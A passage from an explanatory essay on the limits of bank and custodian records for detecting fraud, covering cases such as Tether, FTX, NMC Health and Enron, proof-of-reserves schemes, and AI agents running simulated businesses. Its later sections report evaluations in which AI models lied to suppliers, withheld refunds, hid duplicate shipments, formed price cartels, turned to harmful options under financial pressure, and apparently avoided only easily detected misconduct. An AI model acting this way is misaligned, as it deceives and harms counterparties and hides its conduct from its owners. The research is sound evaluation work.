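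Tricolor owed its largest lenders more than $900 million. Buyers of its bonds faced a separate loss, with more than $945 million of principal still outstanding when it went bankrupt. Tricolor had raised over $1.9 billion by selling these bonds, which were backed by car loans. The SEC's *Daniel Chu; Jerome Kollar; Ameryn Seibold* (2026) alleges that it told investors the loans were free of other claims when its executives knew that many were already double pledged or soon would be.

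Three of the four executives charged have pleaded guilty. The former finance chief, Jerome Kollar, and a finance executive, Ameryn Seibold, did so in December 2025. Law360's *Tricolor's Ex-COO Cops To Fraud Charges Tied To Collapse* reports that the former operating chief followed in June 2026. Chu pleaded not guilty, and Bloomberg Law's *Tricolor Founder Daniel Chu Gets October Trial on Fraud Charges* (2026) gives his trial date as 19 October 2026. Law360's *Tricolor Founder Can't Ax 'Infrequently Charged' Lead Count* reports that in August 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the most serious charge against him, running a continuing financial crimes enterprise, which carries at least ten years in prison.

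First Brands, a supplier of brakes, filters and wipers, filed for bankruptcy less than three weeks after Tricolor. It declared $12 million in its bank accounts and more than $9 billion of liabilities. *First Brands Executives Charged With Multibillion-Dollar Fraud* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2026) sets out the allegations against the company's founder, Patrick James, and his brother Edward. Employees allegedly sold or pledged the same invoices to more than one financier, inflated others, and invented some for sales that never took place.

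In a more elaborate alleged scheme, First Brands' stock of parts was pledged to two groups of lenders. Patrick James owned several companies that were separate from First Brands on paper but had no business of their own. They borrowed from at least three lenders to buy parts from First Brands, pledging the parts as security. The lenders were told that nobody else had a claim on the parts. According to the indictment, First Brands had already pledged them to its senior lenders and still listed them on its own balance sheet. A warehouse keeper who counted the parts for either group would have reached the correct number, but the count would not have shown the other group's claim.

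James then allegedly sent the borrowed money to First Brands through an entity that collected customers' payments and then through First Brands' subsidiaries, so that it looked like ordinary receipts from customers. The bank that held the operating account would have recorded each transfer correctly, and its record would have supported the false explanation that the money came from customers.

Peter Andrew Brumbergs, a former First Brands executive, told a judge in January 2026 that he had falsified financial statements, inflated invoices and double-pledged collateral, according to Bloomberg Law's *First Brands Executive Brumbergs Detailed Fraud in Guilty Plea* (2026). A second executive had confessed by June, according to Parlato's *WHO REALLY KILLED FIRST BRANDS Pt 5* (2026). The James brothers have pleaded not guilty and deny wrongdoing.

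### Money that arrived on the day of the check

A manager can also arrange for money to be in the account when someone checks. The best-documented example is Tether, which issues a crypto token that it promises to redeem for one dollar. Until February 2019, Tether told customers that it held enough traditional currency in reserve to back every token one to one. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets, investigated that claim. Its *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Section 6(c) and (d)* (2021) describes how Tether prepared for an outside review.

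In 2017 Tether hired an accounting firm to compare its reserves with the money held in its name on a single date, 15 September. Tether chose the date, and its leaders knew it in advance. On that day a Tether company opened a new bank account, and Bitfinex, a crypto exchange with the same owners and top managers, transferred $382,064,782 into it.

According to the CFTC, at least 442.5 million tokens were in circulation on the day of the transfer. Tether's general counsel also held some of its money in a trust account, which never contained more than $61.5 million that summer. That account alone held at most 14 cents for each token, but with the transfer Tether could have had just over a dollar for each.

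The CFTC found that the $382 million was part of Tether's reserves, not money borrowed for the occasion. Since June, Bitfinex had been keeping it in its own bank accounts, mixed with its operating funds and its customers' money. Tether may have owned the $382 million, but Bitfinex's bank would have had no reason to think so. If Bitfinex had failed in August, Tether would have had to argue with Bitfinex's customers over whose money it was.

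Tether and Bitfinex together paid $42.5 million to settle with the CFTC, and Tether neither admitted nor denied the findings. Stuart Hoegner, general counsel of Bitfinex, said that Tether had always had adequate reserves and had never failed to meet a redemption request, according to The Block's *CFTC fines Tether and Bitfinex $42.5 million over USDT backing*. New York's attorney general had settled a separate case with both companies in February 2021.

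The new account's bank could confirm how much money arrived and who sent it, but its record would have been the same whether the money was a loan, a gift or a return of Tether's own reserves. The reason for the transfer could only be found in agreements between the two companies, which often didn't exist. The CFTC counted at least 51 arrangements under which third parties held or supplied funds for Tether and Bitfinex, and only 22 had a formal contract.

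A year later, on 1 November 2018, Tether announced that dollars "safely deposited in our bank accounts" fully backed its tokens. That same month it sent $625 million of its reserves to Bitfinex, which was short of cash because it could not withdraw its money from a payment processor registered in Panama. In return, Bitfinex had the processor credit Tether with $625 million on its own ledger. Tether was no poorer on paper, but it had exchanged dollars it could spend for a balance that the CFTC considered "at least encumbered, but more likely wholly unavailable". Tether says that Bitfinex's parent company had repaid the loan in full by January 2021.

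### What daily access adds

The accounting firm that reviewed Tether's reserves saw them only at a single moment, which Tether had chosen. An outsider with daily access to the accounts would have seen the new account opened and filled on the morning of the review, and would have asked where the money had been the day before. In November 2018, they would also have seen $625 million leave the bank within weeks of the announcement that it was there.

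Checking on random dates gives part of this advantage at lower cost. The CFTC compared the currency in Tether's bank accounts with its tokens for each of 791 days from September 2016 and found a shortfall on 573. A reviewer who picked one of those days at random would have had a 72% chance of finding a shortfall, and one who picked three would have had a chance of about 98%. The actual review had almost no chance, because Tether chose the day and could arrange for the money to be there. Crypto firms' proofs of reserves have the same weakness when they cover a single moment, and the PCAOB has warned that they don't show whether a firm borrowed the assets.

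Frequent checks can detect money that moves in and out of an account. They do little to detect a loan that stays there for a year, because the balance doesn't change from day to day, and they can't reveal accounts at banks the outsider doesn't know about. A pledge may not change the balance either. From the end of March 2021 to late September, one of Evergrande Property Services' companies had about RMB 2 billion in pledged deposits at its second bank. Someone who checked the account every morning would have seen the same balance for six months before the bank took the money.

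Daily access would have helped with a different part of the Evergrande scheme. In the first half of July 2021, one of the property manager's companies lent RMB 8.7 billion to a joint venture of China Evergrande, which passed most of it on to outside companies. The money had come back by the end of the month, and by 2 August the property manager's companies had pledged the same amount to four banks. The half-year accounts closed before the money left and the full-year accounts closed long after it returned, so neither closing balance would have shown the transfer. A daily record would have shown RMB 8.7 billion leaving for a company in the parent's group and returning within weeks. That would have given an outside director a very good reason to ask the banks whether the money was pledged, though it would not have proved that it was.

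## Can custody show what the organization owes or has privately promised?

An outsider who suspected that Evergrande Property Services had pledged its deposits at least knew to question the banks that held them. Ordinary debts are harder to find. One reliable look at an account can settle whether it contains $10 million, but no similar check can show that a firm has no debts beyond those in its books, because anyone outside the firm could be a lender. The best list of people to ask usually comes from the firm itself.

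Auditors check for invented assets by picking an item from the books and asking to see it. They can't find unrecorded debts this way, so they start from other evidence, such as a lender's file, a court record or an odd payment, and work back to the debt.

Debt can even make a custodian's statement look better. Firm C, in the earlier example of four firms, has $10 million in the bank, $14 million of unrecorded debt and a net worth of minus $4 million. If it secretly borrows another $5 million, it will have $15 million in the bank and $19 million of debt. Its net worth will still be minus $4 million, but an owner who reads only the bank statement will think the firm is 50% richer.

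A custodian sees some traces of borrowing, because the loan arrives as a deposit and the interest leaves as payments. At 8% a year, Firm C's original $14 million would cost it $1.12 million in annual interest, and someone who reviewed the bank's transactions could ask who was receiving it. But a lender can agree to collect all the interest at the end of the loan, or another company can make the payments. A guarantee may involve no payment until the borrower defaults.

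### Proof of reserves

Crypto exchanges have tried hardest to solve this problem. An exchange holds coins and money for its customers and owes them the same amount back, so its reserves mean little without a figure for what it owes. A proof of reserves is a report or cryptographic demonstration that a crypto firm controls stated assets at a stated moment. After FTX, then one of the largest exchanges, failed in November 2022, several other exchanges published proofs of reserves.

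In 2023 the investor office of the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, responded with a warning, *Exercise Caution With Third-Party Verification/Proof of Reserve Reports*, which gives the views of its staff and not of the board. Besides raising the problem of borrowed assets, the staff wrote that these reports probably don't cover the firm's liabilities or its customers' rights, and that they give no assurance about what happens to the assets afterwards. In some engagements the firm's managers choose the outside accountant's procedures, and managers can also decide whether to publish the result. In the bulletin *Investors in the Crypto Asset Markets Should Exercise Caution*, SEC staff added that some firms had presented such reports as more "precise" than audited accounts.

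Defenders of the idea reply that an exchange can also prove its liabilities. In a November 2022 post that ChainCatcher republished, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described the simplest method. The exchange publishes a list of every customer's username and balance. Each customer looks for their own line, and anyone can add up the total and check that no balance is negative. If the exchange also proves that it controls at least that many coins, it has shown that it can repay its depositors. The drawback is that everyone can see everyone else's balance.

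### A Merkle sum tree with four customers

Gregory Maxwell, a Bitcoin developer, proposed a way to keep most of the list private. *Provisions* (Dagher, Bünz and colleagues, 2015) describes his method, which relies on a hash function to turn any input into a short fingerprint. The same input always gives the same fingerprint, and with a good hash function nobody can in practice find two inputs that share one.

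Suppose an exchange owes 40 coins to Ana, 10 to Ben, 25 to Chloe and 125 to Dev. It arranges the balances in a Merkle sum tree, in which each entry above the bottom row contains the sum of the two entries below it.

| Entry | Coins | What goes into its fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | Her balance, customer number and a random number |
| Ben | 10 | His balance, customer number and a random number |
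| Chloe | 25 | Her balance, customer number and a random number |
| Dev | 125 | His balance, customer number and a random number |
| Ana and Ben | 50 | The sum and the fingerprints of Ana's and Ben's entries |
| Chloe and Dev | 150 | The sum and the fingerprints of Chloe's and Dev's entries |
| Top | 200 | The sum and the fingerprints of the two entries below |

The exchange publishes only the top entry. If Ana wants to check that her coins are counted, the exchange sends her the random number it used for her, Ben's entry without his name, and the combined entry for Chloe and Dev. Ana calculates her own fingerprint, then adds her 40 coins to Ben's 10 and calculates the fingerprint of their combined entry. She adds that 50 to Chloe and Dev's 150 and calculates the top fingerprint. If it matches the one the exchange published, the total of 200 includes her 40 coins.

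Suppose the exchange has only 75 coins left. It can set Dev's balance to zero and publish a total of 75. Ana, Ben and Chloe's checks will all succeed because their balances are in the total, so only Dev can discover the problem.

The exchange could also leave Dev's balance unchanged and add a fake customer with a balance of minus 125. In Maxwell's tree, some customers' proofs would then include an entry with a negative sum, which their software should reject. Designs that hide the sums need another way to rule out negative balances.

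Maxwell's tree also leaks information. Ana learns that some other customer has exactly 10 coins, and the whole world learns the exchange's total. The method that Dagher and colleagues proposed hides both. For each customer, the exchange publishes a commitment, a number that fixes the balance without revealing it:

C = gˣ × hʳ

Here x is the balance, r is a secret random number, and g and h are fixed public values. Multiplying two commitments adds the balances inside them, because gᵃ × gᵇ = gᵃ⁺ᵇ. Anyone can therefore multiply all the commitments to get a commitment to the total without learning the total. The exchange then proves that no balance is negative and that its coins cover the sum. Dagher and colleagues tested the liabilities part with up to two million customers and estimated that a large exchange could run the whole proof every day.

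Two exchanges can borrow from each other by using the same coins in both of their proofs. An optional extension exposes the overlap if both run their proofs on the same state of the blockchain, but it can't expose a private investor who briefly lends an exchange his keys.

Chalkias, Chatzigiannis and Ji (2022) found in *Broken Proofs of Solvency in Blockchain Custodial Wallets and Exchanges* that several high-profile exchanges had implemented their liability proofs incorrectly. Some had shortened their fingerprints to 8 bytes, so a forger can expect to find two inputs with the same fingerprint after roughly four billion attempts, which an ordinary computer can easily make. Others did not ensure that every customer had a unique identifier. If two customers with the same balance also share an identifier, the exchange may be able to show both of them the same entry and count the debt once.

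### The chance that somebody notices

Even a correct proof of liabilities works only if customers check it. Suppose each customer checks with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the exchange leaves out *k* accounts. The chance that nobody notices is

(1 − p)ᵏ

With a 5% checking rate and 50 missing accounts, this is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. An exchange that tried it would very probably get caught. The result depends heavily on the checking rate:

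| Share of customers who check | Chance that nobody notices 50 missing accounts |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% |
| 1% | 61% |
| 5% | 8% |
| 10% | 0.5% |

*LPOR* (Kim, Bator and colleagues, 2026) argues that very few customers check an ordinary Merkle proof because they have to run cryptographic software to do it. It assumes that between 0.01% and 0.1% do, which would give a 1% to 10% chance of catching an exchange that omitted 100 accounts. It proposes instead a public table that splits balances into standard amounts under anonymous labels, so that customers can look up their own lines without special software. It assumes that 0.5% to 5% of customers would do so, which would raise the chance to between 39% and 99%. The whole improvement comes from the higher assumed rate of checking, and both ranges are guesses.

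The formula does not include the amount of money hidden. To hide $500 million, an exchange could leave out 50 customers with $10 million each and face a 92% chance of discovery, or leave out one customer with $500 million and face a 5% chance. Dagher and colleagues expect large customers to check more often than small ones, which would raise the chance of discovery, but a dishonest exchange would still look for the large customer least likely to check.

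A customer who notices that their balance is missing also has to convince others. Dagher and colleagues point out that the customer has no cryptographic evidence of the right balance, because exchanges let people trade with a password instead of a signature. The exchange can say the customer is lying, and some customers with a grudge may lie. Outsiders would probably start to believe the complaints if there were enough of them, or if a court looked at the exchange's records.

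### A creditor who agrees to stay hidden

The formula assumes that everyone whose account is missing has the same chance of checking. When the chances differ, the probability that nobody notices is the product of the separate probabilities:

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₖ)

A creditor who has agreed not to check has a *p* of zero and contributes a factor of one to the product. If all the missing creditors have agreed not to check, the product is one and the fraud goes unnoticed, however diligently everyone else checks. Fifty missing creditors with no such agreement, each with a 5% chance of checking, would expose the exchange 92% of the time, while a single lender who was owed the same total and had agreed not to check would never expose it.

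Mohamed and Karame (2026), in *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities*, describe such a deal. An insolvent exchange asks a customer, Alice, to let it record her balance as zero in the next proof. In return, it promises to let her withdraw her money before other customers, perhaps with a bonus. Alice takes very little risk. If she begins to doubt the exchange, she can run her check, claim to discover that her balance is missing, and complain like any other victim. Nobody could prove that she had agreed to the deal. Earlier researchers argued that a proof would be secure if as few as 0.05% of customers checked, but they assumed that customers check independently and at random.

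Mohamed and Karame propose requiring each customer's signature on every change to their balance. Outside auditors can then verify all the signatures at once. To appear in the proof with a balance of zero, Alice would have to sign a withdrawal, which would count against her if the exchange later refused to pay her. She could still cooperate, but she would have to trust an exchange she knew was insolvent.

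This protects the list of customer accounts, but it can't do much to reveal a debt to a lender who never had an account. If an investment fund lends the exchange $500 million under a private contract, there is no account balance to change or signature to check. The fund may want to keep the loan secret, since news of it could start a rush of withdrawals that would leave the exchange unable to repay. Unlike a cryptographic proof, a law that made unregistered claims unenforceable would give the fund a reason to come forward.

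### FTX and its largest borrower

A proof of liabilities could have exposed FTX's creditor problem, because most of its creditors were customers who didn't know anything was wrong. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned most of Alameda Research, a crypto trading firm. According to the complaints that the SEC and the CFTC filed in December 2022, many FTX customers who deposited dollars were sending them to bank accounts that Alameda controlled, including one in the name of an Alameda subsidiary called North Dimension. Alameda used the money for its own trading and other spending.

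The bank could have reported North Dimension's balance correctly, but it had no record of how much FTX owed each customer, which only FTX's database contained. The bank also had no record of what Alameda owed FTX for those deposits. That debt grew to more than $8 billion, and the CFTC alleged that FTX's executives moved it to an account with no obvious connection to Alameda, which Bankman-Fried called "our Korean friend's account".

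Alameda could also borrow from FTX in ways that other customers could not. Gary Wang, who wrote much of FTX's code, testified at Bankman-Fried's trial that the software let Alameda's balance fall below zero. The software also gave Alameda a $65 billion credit line and exempted it from the automatic sales that FTX used to close other customers' losing positions. Bankman-Fried had told the public that Alameda received no special treatment. A custodian could have counted every coin in FTX's wallets without learning about these privileges, because they were settings in FTX's software.

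A sound proof of liabilities would have listed what FTX owed each customer, and the total would have been billions of dollars more than the money and coins FTX could produce. A careless proof that added up every account in FTX's database could have hidden the gap, because Alameda's balance of about minus $8 billion would have cancelled $8 billion owed to real customers. Each of those customers could still have checked their own balance and found it correct. Enforcing the rule against negative balances could have exposed the gap.

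Genesis, a crypto lender, knew how much it had lent Alameda but relied on Alameda's own list of its other debts. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that she prepared seven alternative balance sheets in June 2022. The one she sent Genesis concealed roughly $10 billion that Alameda had taken from FTX's customers. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023.

### NMC Health's two lists of debts

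NMC Health ran the largest private hospital group in the United Arab Emirates and was a member of the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies listed in London. Its treasury department kept spreadsheets that sorted its borrowings into "Showing" and "Non-Showing". The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates Britain's financial markets, compared the two in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2023). At the end of 2018 the company's debts were as follows:

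| Type of debt | Reported | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Term loans | $1,041 million | $3,709 million |
| Short-term borrowing | $169 million | $1,414 million |
| Convertible bond and sukuk (Islamic bonds) | $783 million | $783 million |
| Total | $1,993 million | $5,907 million |

NMC reported its bonds in full and hid only loans and other credit from individual lenders. A loan from one bank is much easier to omit than a bond that many investors have bought, because the bank may not know what the borrower has told everyone else.

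In February 2019, NMC gave its auditors a detailed breakdown of its accounts that listed only the "Showing" debts. Every loan listed may have been genuine, and an auditor could have confirmed each one with its lender without learning about the other $3.9 billion in debt. By mid-2019, the unreported debt had grown to $4.1 billion.

According to the FCA, the spreadsheets showed that NMC was paying interest and principal on both sets of debts. Those payments had to come from a bank account, so an outsider with a complete and genuine list of transactions could have looked for payments to lenders that were missing from the books. Some of the borrowing was harder to detect this way. Under NMC's supply chain finance arrangements, a financial institution paid NMC's suppliers early and NMC repaid the institution later. The loan went straight to the supplier, so NMC's bank never recorded it as money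 coming in. NMC owed $227 million of this kind at the end of 2018, and the suppliers involved were related to the company.

Muddy Waters, an investment firm that had bet on a fall in NMC's share price, was the first to challenge the company publicly. In a December 2019 report, it questioned NMC's cash balance, asset values and debts, partly because NMC had paid implausibly high prices for some large assets. The shares fell 32% that day. NMC denied everything and said that an independent committee monitored its disclosures, but the FCA later found that the committee did not yet exist. NMC also described one $105 million loan facility as a "back stop" for an acquisition that never happened, when it had actually borrowed the money.

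NMC then hired outside reviewers, who found discrepancies in its bank statements and ledgers. In March 2020 the company announced that it had identified over $2.7 billion of borrowing that its board had not known about or approved. Two weeks later it raised its estimate of total debt to about $6.6 billion, and in April a court put it into administration, a British insolvency procedure.

NMC's administrators sued its auditor, EY, for failing to discover the fraud. They claimed £1.94 billion, largely over undisclosed guarantees (The National, 2026). They alleged that EY had not properly examined NMC's general ledger, the main record of its transactions. Accountancy Age's *EY faces £2bn lawsuit over “extremely serious” audit failings at NMC Health* (2025) reports that they also alleged EY did not control its communication with NMC's banks, which let executives alter statements before EY used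 them. If this is true, EY not only lacked a full list of NMC's debts but also, like Parmalat's auditors, relied on falsified bank documents. EY denied negligence.

The trial lasted from May to October 2025, but the court never ruled. NMC withdrew the claim in January 2026, and Bloomberg Tax's *EY Pays Over £100 Million to Settle NMC Health Legal Claim* (2026) reports a settlement of £105.5 million, with no admission of liability. Bubb Humfryes (2026), in *NMC Health v EY*, regrets the lost judgment, which might have established how sophisticated a fraud has to be before an auditor can be excused for missing it. He also points out that NMC's main creditors were banks, and argues that they were much better placed to investigate the company before lending than EY was when auditing it.

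### Asking the bank about other debts

An auditor who writes to a bank to verify a deposit can ask about loans and guarantees in the same letter, as paragraph .29 of the PCAOB's confirmation standard, AS 2310, suggests. The standard did not apply to NMC, whose auditors worked under British rules, but its wording shows the scope of such a request, which goes to the party that holds the company's cash.

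Suppose a company keeps its money at two banks and has borrowed from both and from a private fund. If the auditor asks both banks about all their dealings with the company, honest replies will reveal both bank loans, including any the company left off its list. They won't reveal the fund's loan, because the fund holds none of the company's cash and the auditor has no reason to write to it. The method therefore works worst when a manager chooses a lender to keep the loan secret.

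Auditors can search a little more widely for debts, but only by writing to parties they can identify. The PCAOB says confirmation can test whether a company's records of debts and unpaid bills are complete. An auditor might send a regular supplier a blank form and ask it to fill in the amount the company owes, even if the books show zero. Auditors can also look for unexplained payments in the bank's list of transactions and write to whoever received them.

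Guarantees are especially hard to find through custody. As long as the borrower keeps up its payments, a guarantor's bank record can show no trace of the guarantee for years. About $4 billion of NMC's debt at the end of 2018 carried a guarantee from the parent company, NMC Health Plc.

### Enron's Nigerian barges

A private promise can also change what a recorded transaction means. Enron, a Texas energy company that collapsed in 2001, owned an interest in three power-generating barges off the coast of Nigeria. In December 1999 it sold the interest to the investment bank Merrill Lynch for $28 million and recorded a profit of about $12 million. Merrill paid $7 million of its own money and borrowed the other $21 million from Enron.

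Prosecutors later alleged that Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, promised Merrill on a conference call shortly before Christmas that Enron would get it out of the investment within six months, at a return of 15% a year. With such a promise, Merrill would have taken almost none of the risk of owning the barges. It would in effect have lent Enron $7 million, so Enron would have had no sale on which to record a profit.

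In June 2000 LJM2, a partnership that Fastow ran, bought Merrill's interest for $7.525 million. Half a year's return on $7 million at 15% a year is $525,000, so the price matches the alleged promise. The match doesn't prove that Fastow made the promise, because the parties could have agreed on a 15% return at the time of the sale.

Independent custody would have helped very little here. An inspector could have found three real barges in Nigeria, a registrar could have confirmed that Merrill owned the interest, and Enron's bank could have confirmed that Merrill's money arrived. The bank might not have seen the payment that ended the deal, because it went from Fastow's partnership to Merrill. The alleged promise was a side agreement, a written or oral promise kept out of the records, and the only direct evidence of it was what the people on the call remembered or had written down.

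Even a criminal trial did not produce a clear answer. In November 2004 a Houston jury convicted four Merrill bankers and an Enron finance executive of conspiracy and fraud, and acquitted an Enron accountant. In August 2006 a federal appeals court overturned the four bankers' conspiracy and fraud convictions. It rejected the prosecution's theory that the bankers had helped Enron's employees deprive the company of their "honest services", because the employees had been pursuing a goal Enron itself had set. The court also found the evidence against one banker, William Fuhs, insufficient. Prosecutors never retried the bankers on those charges.

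The court upheld the convictions of another of the bankers, James Brown, for perjury and obstruction of justice over his grand jury testimony about the supposed promise. It did not find that the promise was imaginary. The defence maintained throughout that Enron had promised only to make its best efforts to find another buyer. That would have left Merrill with a real risk of loss, and Enron might then have been entitled to record a sale. The accounting therefore depended on the exact words used in an unrecorded telephone call.

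### Asking the other party about side agreements

When a complex or significantly unusual transaction carries a significant risk of error or fraud, the PCAOB tells auditors to consider asking the other party to confirm the terms that create the risk (AS 2310, paragraph .30). These may include oral or undisclosed side agreements, if the auditor "has reason to believe that such agreements may exist". For suspicious sales, auditors can also ask customers to confirm that there is no side agreement.

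An auditor would first have had to single out the barge sale. Its $12 million profit was not an obvious place to look, since Enron reported net income of $893 million for 1999. But Enron lent the buyer three-quarters of the price in the last days of the year, which was a fairly good reason for suspicion. The auditor would also have known to ask Merrill, whose name was on the contract.

Merrill might not have answered truthfully. An ordinary lender wants its claim recognized, but a party to a secret promise may want to keep it secret, especially if it earned a fee for the deal or expects more business from the company. An auditor who doubted the bankers' objectivity could write to the bank's legal department instead of the people who negotiated the sale.

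Asking the other party to sign a denial can help even if it is prepared to lie. If Merrill had signed a statement that it had no right to sell the barges back, it would have found it much harder to enforce such a right later. Alice faces the same difficulty under Mohamed and Karame's scheme, because she can hide her balance only by signing away her evidence of it. A signed denial helps less when the promise never depended on the courts, such as when both sides expect to do business for years and would lose more than they gained by breaking their word.

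AI agents can make private promises easily and in large numbers. An agent that runs a shop may offer a customer a refund, guarantee a supplier next month's order, or reach an understanding on prices with a competitor's agent. The shop's bank sees nothing until money moves, if it ever does. But most agents negotiate in writing, so owners who keep a copy of every message where the agent can't edit it can search for promises, which nobody could do with Fastow's telephone call. They would still have to find the message that matters among thousands, and they would miss promises sent from an email account they didn't know about, just as they would miss a debt to an unknown lender.

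## Can custody show how the assets were acquired?

If a shop's AI agent privately agrees with a competitor to raise prices, the main trace at the shop's bank is more money. The bank has no record of why customers paid more. The closing balance is the opening balance plus deposits minus withdrawals, so it is the same whether a deposit was earned honestly or by cheating.

Suppose a vending machine sells 10,000 cans a year at $2.00 each, and its operator buys them for $1.20. The operator could end the year $1,000 richer in at least four ways:

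- It finds a supplier that charges $1.10.
- It gets its present supplier down to $1.10 by inventing a cheaper offer from someone else.
- It agrees with the operator of the next machine that both will charge $2.10, and sales hold up.
- It ignores $1,000 of refunds that it owes for faulty cans.

The closing balance is the same in all four cases. A full list of payments would show more, but it couldn't distinguish honest bargaining from the invented offer, because the supplier receives $1.10 a can either way.

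Anti-money-laundering laws require banks to watch for the proceeds of crime, and banks may ask a customer to explain a large deposit. But those checks are meant to catch suspicious payers and unusual transfers, and there is nothing suspicious or unusual about a card processor sending a vending business a few hundred dollars a week.

### Five balances and the conduct behind them

Outsiders rarely have a full record of a human manager's conduct to compare with the bank balance. When an AI model runs a simulated business, they can have its emails, its notes and much of its reasoning. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (24 September 2026) compares this kind of record with the bank balance in Vending-Bench 2, a one-year simulation that scores a model only on its closing balance. It also covers Vending-Bench Arena, in which several models run machines at the same location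 and can email one another.

| Model | Average closing balance, playing alone | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it was never charged for, and sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, wrote hiding duplicate shipments into its notes as policy, and refused most refunds |
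| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

The balances and the cartels come from different games. Each balance is an average of six runs in which the model had no competitors to fix prices with.

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier refused its request for a discount to $1.00. The model then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. An order of 500 sodas would have cost $500 instead of $675, and a bank would have recorded an ordinary $500 payment to a drinks wholesaler.

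A balance is evidence about conduct only if honest and dishonest managers tend to end up with different balances. Astra and Sol have the two highest average balances, but only one of them lied. Their averages differ by $1,087, about the same as the $1,074 margin of error that Andon Labs gives for Astra's average. An owner who saw only those two balances could not tell which model had lied.

These results don't show whether honesty or lying makes more money, because the five models differ in skill as well as conduct. A fair test would run the same model with and without the lies. Comparisons between related models are only suggestive, and their results are mixed. GPT-6 Sol, the first GPT model that Andon Labs saw lie to suppliers, made one and a half times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but did worse in the simulation, according to Andon Labs'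 *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Opus 5.5 avoided the cartels that Opus 5 had joined and also made less money, but the cartels can't explain the gap between their solo balances.

Some misconduct is also too small to noticeably change a balance. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that across six arena games, Opus 5 paid its customers $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. That is a difference of about $108 a game. The margin of error on Opus 5's average solo balance is $2,094, so an owner could not have spotted the missing refunds in the total.

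### Agreements between rival agents

Price-fixing is particularly hard to detect from a bank account because the account shows only total takings, not the price or the quantity sold. A deposit of $100 could be 50 cans at $2.00 or 40 cans at $2.50. If two operators stop undercutting each other, deposits to both accounts rise, but they would also rise if hot weather increased sales.

AI agents form such agreements fairly readily. *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* tested 2025 models in a simulated auction. The share of games with seriously illegal conduct ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. These scores were assigned by o3, one of the models tested, based on the logs, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution.

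Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) describes a newer case. In separate business simulations that Andon Labs runs internally, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, this is weak evidence that the models differ. If they were equally prone to form cartels, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur about one time in ten.

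The arena games support the same conclusion. Across five of them, only Fable 5 proposed price collusion. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude, and GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more chances to collude, but a larger share of its emails was also about coordination. It still finished with less money than both rivals.

In one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then later considered offering a rival the same thing under the name of market stabilization. Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model decides what to refuse by how easily others could detect an act, not by how much harm it would do, but warns against reading too much into one evaluation. If this is right, an owner who checks only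 the bank account may push an agent towards misconduct that the account doesn't reveal.

A custodian's records would be more useful for detecting circular trading, in which firms inflate their sales by selling to each other. If two coffee roasters each buy $50,000 of beans from the other, both can report $50,000 of extra sales, but the trades don't raise either firm's closing balance. A list of transactions would also show $50,000 going to the other roaster and coming back.

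*CoffeeBench* (2026) gives circular trading as an example of misconduct that a firm can't commit alone. In its simulation, six AI agents run two farms, two roasters and two retailers for 90 days. To study misconduct under pressure, the researchers gave both roasters the same revenue target and varied the model running one of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every improper proposal from the other roaster, while other models often accepted. The revenue target matters because an agent with a cash target would gain nothing from circular trading.

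### When the business is losing money

An owner might expect misconduct mainly from firms in financial trouble, which a custodian is well placed to notice early. *Claude Coke*, a position paper by Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, examines what such firms do. The researchers gave AI agents companies to run, told them to make money, and followed what happened when the companies began losing money.

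The researchers first simulated a supply chain and measured how ordinary failures of coordination between agents could make a business lose money. They then examined which tools the agents used to recover the money. Finally, they tested how readily agents that operate a web browser would complete a purchase at a simulated checkout when the page gave little sign that the deal was illicit. The experiments consisted of 58 runs and about 53,000 decisions. In December 2026, the team repeated them with 16 newer models, two of which had been altered to remove their trained tendency to refuse harmful requests.

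Many of the simulated businesses went bankrupt. Hollbeck and colleagues found that pressure to recover losses could change which tools an agent chose and how often it used them, and that the available options for recovering them were often harmful, such as dealings on the dark web. If an agent rescued a real firm this way, the owner's bank statements would show a few bad months followed by a recovery, and most owners would be relieved and ask no questions.

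Results from other experiments differ on how much losses matter. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), agents chose memes to publish, and the researchers told some of them that their economic survival was at stake. This pressure raised the share of harmful choices by an average of 14.8 percentage points across ten models. The most advanced models also mentioned the harm far less often in their reasoning when under pressure, though models called the same memes harmful 88% of the time when asked to judge them separately.

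*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) looked at actual revenue instead, in a simulated market, and found no detectable link between falling revenue and misaligned messages. Using a three-day trend, the odds of a misaligned message were 0.85 times as high for agents with falling revenue as for the rest, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.28 to 2.45. That interval includes both a large fall and a doubling, so the result does not rule out an effect. The two findings may also be compatible, since an agent that reads a warning about its survival may react more strongly than one whose sales are slipping.

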